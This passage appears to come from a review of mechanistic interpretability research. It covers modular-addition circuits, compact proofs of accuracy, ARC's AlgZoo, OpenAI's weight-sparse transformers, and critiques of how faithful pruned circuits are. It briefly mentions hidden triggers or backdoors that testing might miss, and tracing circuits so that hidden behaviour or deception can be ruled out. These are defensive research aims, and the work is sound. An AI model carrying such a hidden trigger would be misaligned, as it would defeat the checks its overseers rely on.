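In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) argued that another network trained on the same task might not learn the same algorithm. They trained networks on addition modulo 59 and called the algorithm above the "clock". The clock has to multiply values that depend on a by values that depend on b, which attention can do. When they fixed the attention so that it only averaged the two inputs, the network seemed to use a different method, which they called the "pizza".

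The average of two points on a circle lies inside the circle. On a clock face, the midpoint of 2 and 4 lies in the direction of 3, and so does the midpoint of 1 and 5. All pairs with the same sum have their midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network only needs to work out which line, or which slice of the pizza, the midpoint belongs to. The score for c becomes:

|cos(w(a−b)/2)| × cos(w(a+b−c))

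The extra factor is a weakness because it is zero when a and b are opposite each other, like 1 and 7 or 2 and 8. Their midpoint is then the centre of the circle, which lies on every line.

Zhong and colleagues could therefore tell the algorithms apart by checking whether the score of the right answer depended on the distance between a and b. It did in the network with fixed attention. When they kept just one of its circles, the pizza formula explained 99 percent of the variance in the logits and the clock formula 75 percent. The network got 32.8 percent of sums right with one circle and 91.4 percent with three, since numbers that are opposite on one circle usually aren't opposite on another.

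This looked like bad news for anyone hoping to explain one network and apply the explanation to its relatives. Later studies have taken back a good part of it. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, worked out what the neurons do in the pizza networks, which earlier studies had left as a black box. Each neuron has its own offset φ, and together the neurons approximate an integral over all offsets from −π to π:

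∫ ReLU(cos(w(a+b)/2 + φ)) cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(w(a+b−c))

This is the same method as estimating the area under a curve by adding up thin rectangles, with each neuron as one rectangle. Yip and colleagues also found that the clock formula fitted the full logits of their supposed pizza network better than the pizza formula did (R² of 0.98 against 0.86). The neurons also had a weaker wave at twice their main frequency, which provided the logits where the pizza method fails.

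In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) compared hundreds of trained networks. They found that networks with fixed attention and those with ordinary attention form nearly the same disc of midpoints, and they concluded that the pure clock doesn't arise in practice. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes both kinds of network as carrying out a rough version of the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. Very loosely, each frequency narrows the answer down to a few candidates, such as 7 and 15 for frequency 14 in the table, and only the right answer is a candidate at every frequency.

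The circles have held up, and *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) lists seven studies that found them. In 2025, researchers were still revising their account of the middle step, between the circles and the scores. So it seems an explanation can predict a network's outputs almost perfectly, pass its ablation tests, and still be wrong about part of the mechanism.

### From an explanation to a guarantee

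The network has only 12,769 possible inputs, so anyone can measure its accuracy by running them all. This becomes impossible as inputs get longer, and an explanation of how the network works might then offer a shortcut to measuring accuracy. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested this idea in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* on a different task, naming the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. That task has 16,777,216 possible inputs, still few enough to check them all for comparison.

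Transformers with one attention head and no neurons were right 99.92 percent of the time on average across 151 trained models. The head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the next smaller one, and copies whatever it attends to.

A compact proof turns such an explanation into a calculation on the weights whose result can never exceed the true accuracy. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the goal as a worst-case bound that is as tight as possible and as cheap as possible to verify. Gross and colleagues tried 102 strategies, including these three:

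| What the proof checks | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Every input | about 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Inputs with at most three different numbers | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Worst cases for groups of such inputs | about 2 million | 70.2% |

In the second proof, Gross and colleagues used the network's structure to show that if the network is right on inputs made up of the largest number, the last number and one other, it must also be right on inputs that mix several others. The third also uses the fact that attention depends almost entirely on a number's size, so the proof can treat many smaller numbers together and assume the worst case for them.

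The proof has to hold even if everything the explanation leaves out takes its most harmful value, which is a much stricter test than ordinary ablation. In these networks, one simple pattern in the attention weights was about 620 times stronger than the next, so the leftover part was tiny. But the attention scores come from multiplying several matrices, each with its own leftover part. Gross and colleagues had no short description of how these parts combine, so when they simplified each matrix separately, they had to assume that all the errors reinforced one another. This made the error estimate orders of magnitude too large and the guarantee worthless.

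For example, a hundred leftover terms of size 0.01 with random signs typically add up to about 0.1, but someone who knows nothing about the signs must allow for a total as large as 1. Gross and colleagues suspect that in many networks there is no short, readable explanation of why the noise cancels. If they are right, this problem will get worse with every added layer.

Even the better of the two short proofs justifies only limited trust. It guarantees 95.3 percent accuracy, which allows nearly 790,000 wrong answers, while the networks actually made about 13,000. The proof therefore could not rule out a hidden trigger that affected one input in ten thousand.

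### Proofs for other networks

Yip and colleagues applied the same method to their account of neurons as rectangles. For the four main frequencies of one network, they proved, without running every input, that the sum over neurons was within 48 to 70 percent of the exact integral. The true error was 3 to 5 percent. The bound is too loose to be of much practical use, but it shows that the explanation captures something real, because a proof that used no insight into the network could not have brought the bound below 100 percent.

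Compact proofs have perhaps been most useful for exposing bad explanations. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) studied networks that combine two rearrangements of five objects. Earlier researchers had published two competing explanations of how such networks work, but Wu and colleagues could not get a useful guarantee from either. Using a new explanation that combined parts of both, they proved that 45 of 100 networks were at least 95 percent accurate, in about a third of the time needed to run every input. They could guarantee nothing for most of the other networks, and when they examined those, they found that many did not work the way the new explanation described.

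They also repeated an ablation-style experiment by one of the earlier teams on a network that they knew did not fit that team's explanation, and the results still supported the explanation. However, a failed proof is weaker evidence, because the problem may be in the proof itself. Without one algebraic trick, Gross and colleagues' guarantee would have been 35 percent instead of 70 percent, for about the same amount of computation.

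Researchers have so far written these proofs by hand, which *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) calls the main bottleneck for larger models. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), Ladner and Althoff used automatic verifiers on a narrower question about real language models. Researchers often read a model through a stand-in for one of its layers, such as a sparse autoencoder, and Ladner and Althoff tested how far the stand-in can drift from the layer when words are replaced with synonyms. In GPT-2 the gap was substantial and grew in later layers. Loose proofs can't fully explain this, because they also found actual inputs with growing errors. Retraining one stand-in with verification in mind cut the proven gap by about 90 percent, but even then they could guarantee only that two or three of the 20 most active features would stay the same. Part of this instability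 comes from GPT-2 itself, which changed its predicted next token for 21 percent of the single-synonym replacements. The verifiers handle one layer at a time and don't yet scale to a whole model.

### Networks with a few hundred weights that nobody had explained

In January 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded Gross and colleagues' project, published *AlgZoo*, a collection of very small networks, as a challenge to the field. The networks have between 8 and 1,408 parameters and are trained on simple tasks such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. The largest that ARC believed it more or less fully understood had 32 parameters. ARC had also put substantial effort into understanding one with 432 parameters, but failed.

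ARC has an unusually demanding standard for explaining a network, which is to estimate its accuracy by reasoning from its weights, without running it on examples. ARC tests such an estimate in two ways. The first checks whether it comes as close to the true accuracy as random sampling does with the same amount of computation. The second, called surprise accounting, counts in bits the facts about the weights that someone has to check and that could easily have been otherwise, then adds any surprise that remains in the accuracy itself. ARC considers a network fully understood when this total is no larger than the number of bits of optimization used to select the network.

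The smallest network that ARC analyzes in detail has ten parameters and finds the second-largest of two numbers, which is the smaller one. ARC checked the signs of all ten parameters and whether four of them were larger or smaller than 1 in absolute value (14 bits). It then compared pairs of coefficients in four regions of the input (4 bits) and confirmed that in two other regions the coefficients were equal to within about one part in 2,000 (22 bits). These 40 bits imply that the network should be wrong about once in 13,000 tries, which is very close to the measured rate. Sampling would have needed tens of thousands of examples to show this. If this could be done for large models, it would help with the rare failures that testing tends to miss.

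The 432-parameter network reads ten numbers one at a time, updates 16 neurons after each, and is right 95.3 percent of the time. ARC found that one neuron stores roughly the largest number seen up to the previous step, and that others store the largest number with one entry left out. ARC used this idea to build a 22-neuron network by hand that is right 99 percent of the time. It couldn't derive the trained network's 95.3 percent accuracy, however, because it couldn't match most of that network's neurons to those in its own design and had no control over the errors in its approximations. Even without that derivation, the account might meet the standard for an explanation in many interpretability papers.

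A network with 227,000 weights has a formula while one with 432 doesn't, partly because of ARC's standard for full understanding. ARC doesn't think existing work on modular addition shows that the field could fully understand the *AlgZoo* networks by that standard. The task probably matters too, because addition on a circle has so much symmetry that a few waves describe nearly all the weights, and a list of ten arbitrary numbers has no similar symmetry. So a small number of weights doesn't by itself make a network readable. ARC considers full understanding of such networks "practically a prerequisite" for fully understanding language models, which can easily do the same tasks.

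The five neurons that ARC deciphered have few strong connections, and most of the other 11 are more densely connected. OpenAI built weight-sparse language models to test whether training can remove most such connections from the start.

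## OpenAI's small language models trained with almost all weights at zero

In a dense model, almost all the weights are nonzero, so every neuron reads from and writes to nearly every channel of the residual stream (a channel is one number in the stream's list). Nothing in training discourages the model from spreading a concept over many neurons or using one neuron for several concepts. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, reasoned that this would change if each neuron had only a few connections, because a concept spread over twenty neurons would use up connections needed elsewhere. They trained transformers at OpenAI with almost all weights at exactly zero, and made them much wider than usual to compensate.

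The superposition hypothesis also suggests training sparse models. If a dense network is a compressed version of a much larger and less tangled one, it might be easier to train something like the larger network directly than to recover it afterwards. Gao and colleagues were also dissatisfied with tools that convert a trained model's activations into new features, because a circuit made of those features may partly reflect the conversion. In a weight-sparse model, a circuit consists of the model's own neurons and weights.

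### Softmax linear units

A group at Anthropic had already tried to train more legible language models by changing the neurons' activation function. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, used a function called SoLU:

SoLU(x) = x × softmax(x)

Softmax, which also turns logits into probabilities, gives most of the total to the largest numbers. Large activations therefore suppress small ones: (4, 1, 4, 1) becomes roughly (2, 0, 2, 0). A feature spread evenly over four neurons, (1, 1, 1, 1), shrinks to a quarter of its size, while (4, 0, 0, 0) hardly changes. This favors putting each feature on its own neuron.

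The SoLU neurons seemed much easier to interpret, but the models performed like ordinary ones 30 to 50 percent smaller. Elhage and colleagues recovered the performance by adding a LayerNorm, a step that shifts and rescales a list of numbers to a standard average and spread. They spent a minute or two examining each of several hundred neurons without knowing which model it came from. In models of up to 40 layers, they found a plausible explanation for about 60 percent of SoLU neurons, compared with 35 percent of ordinary ones. The gap was smaller in the largest model, which had 64 layers and about 50 billion weights, at 42 percent compared with 33 percent.

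The LayerNorm probably restored the performance by allowing superposition again. If eight neurons have the activations (1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0), SoLU shrinks each 1 to 0.18, but LayerNorm then turns the list into four 1s and four −1s, just as it would have without SoLU. The spread-out feature reaches the rest of the network at full strength, although it looks negligible in the activations before the LayerNorm. In an informal check of a neuron that seemed to respond to "left" and "right", weak activations after the LayerNorm were much more likely to come from unrelated text.

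Elhage and colleagues also later lost confidence in their measure, because the evaluators had seen only text that strongly activated a neuron, and a neuron can have one meaning at high activations and several at low ones. A constraint on weights is harder to get around by rescaling, because no later rescaling can restore a connection whose weight is exactly zero.

### Training and pruning

Most of Gao and colleagues' models have eight layers and 2,048 residual channels. The researchers trained the models on Python code generated by larger OpenAI models, some of it deliberately simple and repetitive. After each training step, they keep the weights with the largest absolute values in every matrix and set the rest to zero, so the set of connections can change throughout training. For example, suppose a matrix may keep two of its four weights, which are 0.51, 0.020, 0 and 0. If the next step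 changes them to 0.50, 0.018, 0.019 and −0.004, the third weight replaces the second.

The models start out dense, and the number of weights allowed to be nonzero usually falls over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, only about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero at the end. At many points in the network, Gao and colleagues also kept only the largest quarter of the activations and set the rest to zero. They left one component dense, a table that scores each possible next token from the current token alone. The table is easy to interpret, and with it the sparse weights don't need to encode which tokens often occur together.

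OpenAI's researchers wrote 20 small tasks to test whether the models were easier to understand. In each task, the model has to choose between two possible next tokens in a piece of Python code. One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. Another is to follow a variable's name with `.add` if the variable holds a set or `+=` if it holds a string.

They then searched for the smallest circuit that could do each task. They divided the model very finely into nodes, which are single neurons, single channels inside an attention head, and single places where a layer reads from or writes to a residual channel. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes, so one neuron that reads from one channel and writes to one channel makes a circuit of three nodes and two edges. Each node gets a switch, and an automatic procedure adjusts the switches to minimize:

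task loss + λ × (number of nodes left on)

Here λ sets how strongly the procedure favours small circuits. A switched-off node stays at its mean activation over the training text. Each switch is either on or off, so the procedure replaces it with a smooth curve when calculating which way to adjust it.

The target was a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the correct token a probability of about 86 percent. Guessing between the two tokens gives a loss of 0.69. Gao and colleagues did 256 pruning runs for each combination of model and task to find good settings. The pruned models were often badly calibrated, so they rescaled and shifted the models' final logits, though they say it's unclear whether this is principled.

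OpenAI's researchers chose mean ablation over activation patching, which copies activations between two versions of a prompt, because patching can miss part of a circuit. In the task about sets and strings, both versions of a prompt use the same variable name, so patching doesn't change the activations of the nodes that carry the name. It would therefore leave those nodes out of the circuit, even though the model can't do the task without them.

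When the sparse and dense models had equal loss on the training text, the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller. Removing a circuit from an otherwise intact sparse model severely damaged the model's performance on the task, so the circuits passed a test of necessity as well as one of sufficiency.

When Gao and colleagues set more weights to zero in a model of fixed size, its circuits got smaller but it predicted code less well. When they made the model wider and kept the number of nonzero weights the same, its circuits got smaller and it predicted code better. The wider model has fewer connections per neuron and more possible places for them. This is encouraging because a more readable model doesn't always have to be less capable. But Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and Barez and colleagues still describe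 this as a challenge in late 2026.

### Closing a quotation

When a string opens with the token `("` or `('`, the model must close it with the matching `")` or `')`. The circuit for this has 12 nodes and 9 edges, few enough to follow by hand.

1. The opening token writes to the residual stream at its own position. According to OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), single and double quotes go to different channels.
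2. Two neurons in the first MLP layer read these channels. One is a quote detector, which is positive for both kinds of quote. The other is a quote type classifier, positive for double quotes and negative for single ones.
3. In a later attention layer, one head uses the detector as its key and the classifier as its value. The query at the last token is practically constant, so the head attends to whichever earlier token has a large key, namely the opening quote.
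4. The head copies the classifier's value to the last token. A positive value raises the score of `")`, and a negative one raises the score of `')`.

Suppose the attention score is 6 for the opening quote and 0 for each of four other tokens. The opening quote then gets e⁶/(e⁶ + 4), or 99 percent, of the attention. If the classifier's value is +1 for a double quote and −1 for a single quote, the head adds 0.99 or −0.99 to the last token's stream. With 200 other tokens, it would add only 0.67 or −0.67, but the sign would still indicate the type of quote.

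Gao and colleagues confirmed that the query is nearly constant by fixing it at one value on all the training text, which raised the loss by just 0.000026. They also found that, on ordinary code outside the task, a node that receives the head's output is positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted strings and close to zero elsewhere. But they chose this node as a good example, and others in the circuit are less consistent.

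The two neurons and the head's channels have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses 9 of them. Gao and colleagues are therefore optimistic that someone could find this circuit by following the weights, without first knowing the task. Finding circuits this way would be very useful for ruling out hidden behaviour, because nobody knows which task to test.

### Counting brackets by taking an average

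Another task is to close a Python list with one bracket or two, depending on whether the list is nested inside another. The circuit that Gao and colleagues found uses an average rather than a real count of the brackets. The token for an opening bracket writes to three residual channels, and an attention head in an early layer combines them into a value that is high at opening brackets. This head gives every token about the same attention, so its output is the average of that value over all the text so far. The head writes this average to a residual channel that represents how deeply the list is nested.

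A second head turns this average into a yes-or-no decision. It has an attention sink, a built-in constant that draws attention away from the tokens. The sink takes nearly all the attention when the average is low, so the head outputs almost nothing. Once the average is high enough, most of the attention goes to the tokens and the head raises the score for the double bracket.

For an illustration, let the value be 1 at each opening bracket and 0 at every other token, and let the second head respond when the average is above 0.12:

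| Text so far | Opening brackets | Tokens | Average | Model closes with | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat list | 1 | 12 | 0.083 | ] | ] |
| Nested list | 2 | 12 | 0.167 | ]] | ]] |
| Nested list with a longer row | 2 | 20 | 0.100 | ] | ]] |
| Flat list after a comment with three stray brackets | 4 | 24 | 0.167 | ]] | ] |

The extra tokens in the third row dilute the average until the model treats a nested list as a flat one. In the last row, brackets in an unrelated comment raise the average. Gao and colleagues predicted both errors from the circuit and then produced them. A comment with unmatched brackets made the model close a flat list twice, and the unpruned model closed very long nested lists only once. The errors on long lists closely tracked the activation of the nesting channel.

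This is good evidence for the second kind of trust, predicting behaviour on new inputs, because the explanation led the researchers to failures that weren't in the original task. Dense models of similar capability also failed on long lists, so a circuit found in a legible model helped to find a weakness in ordinary ones. The dense models might fail because of a different mechanism, though.

The description also simplifies the model. The next attention layer does similar averaging and adds to the same channel. Gao and colleagues removed this second contribution and scaled up the first head's output to compensate. They first checked that the second contribution was mostly redundant. Replacing it with a multiple of the first raised the loss on ordinary code by 0.0007, compared with 0.004 for deleting it. They warn that using this kind of rescaling freely can hide superposition. The channels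 in the simplified circuit have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and the parts they left out have another 1,217, so tracing this circuit without knowing the task would be difficult.

### How much of the rest is readable

Gao and colleagues chose three circuits because they looked simple, then explained them by hand. Each took a researcher about a day. The third circuit tracks whether a variable named "current" holds a set or a string. One attention head copies the variable's name to the token where it gets its value. A later head matches that copied name with the variable's next use and copies the type to that use. The researchers consider this circuit only partly interpretable.

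Some nodes in the circuits, especially those for harder tasks, still respond to several things, and some concepts are still spread over a few nodes. A full explanation often has to account for the size of a node's activation, not just whether the node is active. For example, the nesting channel has one level outside lists, another inside a flat list and a third inside a nested one. Gao and colleagues also accept that mean ablation is an imperfect test of faithfulness. A replication, *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (2026), mostly reproduced the smaller circuits but disputes that they show what the full model computes.

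In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) studied how legible individual weights are without choosing any tasks. They took random nonzero weights from the MLP layers, set each one to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed most. A language model then wrote short Python rules for when each weight matters, such as "the previous token is a quotation mark". To test a rule, they restored the weight only where the rule applied, and then only where it didn't.

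Suppose removing the weight raises the loss from 2.0000 to 2.0010. If restoring it only where the rule applies lowers the loss to 2.0001, the rule recovers 90 percent of the weight's effect. If restoring it everywhere else lowers the loss only to 2.0009, those places account for the other 10 percent. A rule had to recover at least 75 percent of the effect, leave at most 25 percent for the other places, apply to no more than half of all tokens, and keep working on new text.

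| Model | Nonzero weights with a reliable rule |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model of Python code | 15.0% |
| Sparse model of simple stories | 9.6% |
| Dense model of simple stories | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense model | 0.4% |

The comparison between the two story models is the most informative because they have the same architecture. Sparse training clearly helps, and about a quarter of the weights with the largest effects in the sparse models had a reliable rule. But most of the remaining weights had no short description that passed. The rules also describe only when a weight matters, not what it does, so they are not full explanations. Most of the work needed to rule out hidden behaviour in one of these models would still remain.

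### The cost of zeros

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as dense models of similar capability, both to train and to run. One reason is that AI chips get most of their speed from multiplying solid blocks of numbers. An Nvidia H100 can do about 989 trillion operations per second in the units built for this and only about 60 trillion in the rest of the chip. When the nonzero weights are scattered at random, the chip must either multiply mostly by zeros in the fast units or skip the zeros and use the slower ones. During training, any zero weight may become nonzero again, so the procedure has to compute updates for the zero weights too.

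Better software would help, and Gao and colleagues expect to waste less training on neurons that never become active. But they argue that even a chip designed for sparse models couldn't make them as efficient as ordinary models, because it would need extra space for wiring between arbitrary pairs of numbers. They conclude that nobody will be able to build frontier models this way.

In his forum summary, *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (leogao, 2025), Leo Gao sets the more modest goal of a fully interpretable model at about the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020. Researchers might learn from such a model which kinds of circuit to look for in larger ones. Daniel Kokotajlo asked in a comment how the method would scale to circuits for something like a model's high-level goals, which presumably involve far more than two neurons and a couple of attention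 channels. The paper doesn't really answer this. Gao and colleagues expect circuits for complex behaviour in more capable models to be extremely large even if all goes well, and they think people may need automated tools to make sense of them. They also allow that capable models may do some things in ways that have no simple description.

### Bridges to dense models

If sparse models take too much compute to use in practice, they could still help explain dense ones. Gao and colleagues tried this by training a sparse model alongside an already trained dense model, with bridges linking the two before every attention and MLP stage. Each bridge has an encoder, which converts the dense model's activations at that point into the sparse model's, and a decoder, which converts them back.

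Besides predicting code, the sparse model and the bridges must produce converted activations that are close to the real ones and mixed runs that give nearly the same predictions as the dense model. A mixed run starts in one model, crosses a bridge and finishes in the other. A four-layer model has eight stages, so there are 2⁸ = 256 ways to assign each stage to one of the two models, but Gao and colleagues trained only on runs that cross over once.

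With the bridges, OpenAI's researchers could choose a readable node in the sparse model and change the corresponding activations in the dense one. For the quotation task, they chose a channel that represents the quote type. They gave the dense model a double-quoted string, calculated how the channel would differ for a single-quoted string, and used the bridge to add the corresponding change to the dense model's activations. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single quote. In a second experiment, they altered a channel that marks lines that start with words such as "if" or "while" and end in a colon. The dense model became more likely to put a colon after "return True", but the effect was weaker than in the first experiment.

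So the dense model uses information about the quote type that researchers can locate and change through a readable channel. This doesn't show that the dense model works out the quote type, or uses it, by the same steps as the sparse model. Gao and colleagues trained the bridges to make the two models interchangeable at each stage, and two different calculations can produce matching activations. They call these results preliminary, which is about as much as two interventions on small models can support. They suggest training bridged sparse models on narrow but important kinds of text, such as examples of deception or refusal, so that researchers don't have to explain everything a large model does.

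Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, give a reason to be cautious about carrying circuits over from one model to another without a bridge. They trained dense and sparse versions of one transformer to predict steps in simple logical proofs. When they compared groups of connections in the two versions' circuits, the overlap was low and sometimes close to chance. The two models may do the same computation in different places, but then someone who has found it in the sparse model still has to search for it in the dense one.

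### Attempts to make sparsity cheaper

To reduce the compute that sparse training needs, OpenAI suggested extracting sparse circuits from existing dense models or finding more efficient ways to train for interpretability. Researchers have since made some progress on both. The simplest gain is faster software. The training code from *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* runs about three times as fast as OpenAI's, which helps with experiments but is small next to a compute gap of 100 to 1,000 times.

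Sparsely trained models have not obviously become larger. Sheng and Fu's transformer has about 416 million weights, but it has the same depth and width as most of OpenAI's models, and at most 90 percent of its weights are zero, compared with 99.9 percent in OpenAI's sparsest. After training the model further with reinforcement learning, they removed the parts of a circuit that it used for proofs combining several rules but not for the single rules. Accuracy fell on the combined proofs but remained mostly intact on the single rules. This suggests that the model had fairly separate parts for combining rules, at least in an artificial task with known rules.

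Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, returned to making activations sparse instead of weights, but with a stricter rule than SoLU's. Their model has five layers, each with 8,192 neurons, and only the eight most active neurons in a layer keep their activations for any token. The rest are exactly zero, so a LayerNorm couldn't restore them. They trained the model on simple children's stories and found that the loss roughly follows

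loss = 1.696 × M^(−0.038) × K^(−0.015)

where M is the number of neurons divided by the number of residual channels and K is how many neurons stay active. Going from 64 active neurons to eight raises the loss by about 3 percent, and making the layers about 2.3 times as wide cancels this out. If that held for large models, legibility would be fairly cheap, but the formula comes from 35 very small ones.

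Korznikov and colleagues tested whether the neurons were readable by having a language model describe each one and then use the description to predict which new passages would activate it. The predictions were right 87 percent of the time, compared with 61 percent for a dense model with the same loss and 50 percent for guessing. The test favoured passages that activate a neuron strongly, so it may share some of the weakness that Elhage and colleagues found in their own test. For 14 of 15 prompts, a circuit of at most 50 neurons reproduced at least 95 percent of the model's probability for its prediction, and the median circuit had 12 neurons. These circuit sizes aren't comparable with the 12 nodes in OpenAI's quote circuit, because Korznikov and colleagues counted only MLP neurons and found a separate circuit for each prompt, while OpenAI's circuit covers a whole task and includes the parts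 inside the attention head.

Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) worked with larger models in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*. They took finished dense models and trained them further to use fewer attention links between tokens, penalizing each link and automatically adjusting the penalty to keep the loss near a target. In OLMo-7B, which has seven billion weights, only 0.44 percent of the links remained, while the loss rose from 2.25 to about 2.29. The circuits for some tasks had up to 100 times fewer edges between attention heads and MLP layers. This makes it much easier to see where information moves, but each MLP layer is still a dense block that needs its own explanation.

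A third approach leaves the dense model's behaviour nearly as it was and rewrites its weights. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, approximate a weight matrix W as the product of two sparse matrices:

W ≈ AB

A new set of units sits between A and B. Each unit reads from a few inputs and writes to a few outputs, much like a neuron in OpenAI's sparse models. Researchers can switch these units off one by one to find circuits. Fitting A and B took less than 1 percent of the data that competing methods needed to reach the same accuracy, and the resulting circuits usually had fewer connections.

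The method takes little enough compute that Yan and colleagues could try it on Qwen3.5-27B, a model with 27 billion weights, but they replaced only one of its matrices. The largest model in which they have replaced all the attention and MLP matrices, 48 in total, is GPT-2 Small, which dates from 2019 and has about 124 million weights. The small errors from each replacement could build up, so they had to train the remaining nonzero values further to bring the model's predictions closer to the original's.

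## Whether the small circuits are what the model really computes

Most of the evidence that weight-sparse models are readable comes from pruning. Gao and colleagues searched each model for the smallest set of nodes that could do a task, and took a small set as a sign of a simple mechanism. But a search that can switch thousands of nodes on and off might assemble a working circuit that the full model never uses. Jacob Drori tested this in Anthropic's Fellows Program and published the results in 2026 as *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*.

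Drori trained three sparse models and a dense one on simple stories. All four models have two layers, and the sparse ones have between 0.5 and 1.3 million nonzero weights. The first task was to continue "when leo ran to the beach" with "he" or "she", the second was to choose "him" or "her" in a sentence about two people, and the third was to end a sentence with a full stop or a question mark. On both pronoun tasks, the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one. On the punctuation task, only two of the three sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller than on the pronoun tasks.

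The circuits also looked readable. For example, the one for question marks seems to check whether a question word comes before the pronoun ("do you") or after it ("you do").

### Four reasons for doubt

Drori then invented a task that the model had no reason to have learned. The correct next word was "when" if the sentence named a woman and "is" if it named a man, as in "when rita went to the woods, when". Pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95 percent of the time. The ordinary "he" or "she" task needed about 10 nodes for a similar loss, so real skills are easier to extract than invented ones, but 30 nodes is still very few for a skill that the model doesn't have.

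A commenter on the post, who had seen similar results with another method, suspected that the search keeps some nodes and removes others that normally cancel them out. Suppose four nodes respond to women's names and change the score for "when" by +3, +1, −2 and −2. In the full model, these changes add up to zero. If the search keeps only the first two nodes, a woman's name adds 4 to the score. There are about 10⁵⁷ ways to choose 30 nodes out of 1,000, so the search has many chances to find a combination like this.

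Pruning can also remove an important step. In the full model, one attention head locates the name and carries information from it to the last token. In a pruned circuit that predicts "he" or "she", the same head gives every token equal attention, because pruning removed all its queries and keys. The circuit still works because the remaining values are large at names and tiny everywhere else. Someone who studied only this circuit wouldn't learn that the full model uses attention to locate the name.

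Some nodes had a different meaning after pruning. In one circuit for question marks, a node distinguished questions from statements. But in the full model, the same node's activation at the end of a sentence didn't predict whether the sentence was a question, so it couldn't have been distinguishing the two there.

The fourth problem bears most directly on predicting new behaviour. In the "him" or "her" task, the pronoun should match the first person in the sentence. All the sentences that Drori used for pruning paired a man with a woman, so two different rules gave the right answer:

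| Sentence so far | Match the first name | Opposite of the second name | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| when leo went to the shop, mia urged | him | him | him |
| when rita was at the house, alex hugged | her | her | her |
| when leo went to the shop, alex urged | him | her | him |

The full model scored 89 percent on mixed pairs and 81 percent on same-gender pairs, so it must have been using something like the first rule. Drori pruned it 100 times from different random starting points, and 77 of the circuits reached the target loss. Many of these 77 were almost always wrong on same-gender pairs, as the second rule would be. Anyone relying on such a circuit would predict errors where the full model is usually right, and whether they got one would depend on the random starting point.

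### How layer normalization helps a pruned model cheat

Part of the problem is layer normalization, which probably also allowed superposition to return in the SoLU models. It rescales the residual stream to a standard size before the transformer calculates its logits. Pruning removes much of what the nodes normally add to the stream, so the rescaling amplifies what is left.

For example, suppose the part of the stream that favours the right answer has length 10, and everything else, at right angles to it, has length 30. The whole stream then has length √(10² + 30²) = 31.6. If the model rescales it to length 1, the useful part becomes 10/31.6 = 0.32. Now suppose a pruned circuit supplies only a tenth of the useful part, but everything else has also shrunk to length 1. The stream has length 1.41, and the useful part becomes 1/1.41 = 0.71 after rescaling, so the circuit is more confident in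 the right answer than the full model. If the circuit's stream were divided by the full model's 31.6 instead, its useful part would be only 0.03.

When Drori fixed the scale at the full model's values, the circuits needed many more nodes to reach the same loss. They also did better on same-gender pairs in the sparse model with 3,072 residual channels, but worse in the one with 1,024, which Drori found surprising. The worse result may partly be bad luck, because Drori tuned the pruning settings only once for each model and task. But it suggests that fixing the scale isn't enough to make circuits faithful.

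The effect also appears in image classifiers. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (Zhang, 2026) extracted circuits from dense classifiers and from ones with most weights removed after training. Fixing the scale lowered the accuracy of the dense model's circuits by 22.6 percentage points, but lowered accuracy by only 11.3 points for circuits from a model with 90 percent of its weights removed. Rescaling can therefore distort a comparison between dense and sparse models. To prevent any amplification, Zhang divides by the full model's scale or the pruned model's, whichever is larger.

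Transformers may also work without normalization. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) replaced all 25 normalization steps in a model about the size of GPT-2 with fixed operations, and after further training the loss was only 0.0087 higher.

### What this means for OpenAI's circuits

Drori concludes that the pruning procedure is flawed and that the results are weak evidence about sparse training itself. Some of the trouble may come from Drori's early decision to set removed nodes to zero, made because this gave smaller circuits. OpenAI set them to their average activation. Drori now thinks that using averages might have given more faithful circuits, although the circuit for "he" or "she" would then have had about 100 nodes. None of the four tests used OpenAI's own models or circuits, so we don't know how those would have done.

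Gao and colleagues concede that mean ablation is imperfect and that their circuits aren't fully faithful by stricter standards. Setting nodes to their average can put a model into states it never normally reaches, but they argue that this should hurt performance much more often than it helps, so it is unlikely to make a circuit look better than it is. That seems right for a circuit picked in advance. But a search tries many combinations and keeps the ones that score well, so it will tend to find the rare cases where the disturbance helps.

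Removing a circuit damages the full model, which shows that the circuit's nodes matter, but those nodes could still play different roles in the full and pruned models.

The bracket circuit has better support because OpenAI's researchers used it to find real errors in the unpruned model. Many of Drori's circuits failed this kind of test. The finding that sparse models have circuits 16 times smaller is less certain, because it is an average over all 20 tasks and depends on the pruning procedure. Drori suggests repeating the comparison with a procedure that rewards faithfulness as well as small size.

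### Tests that are harder to fool

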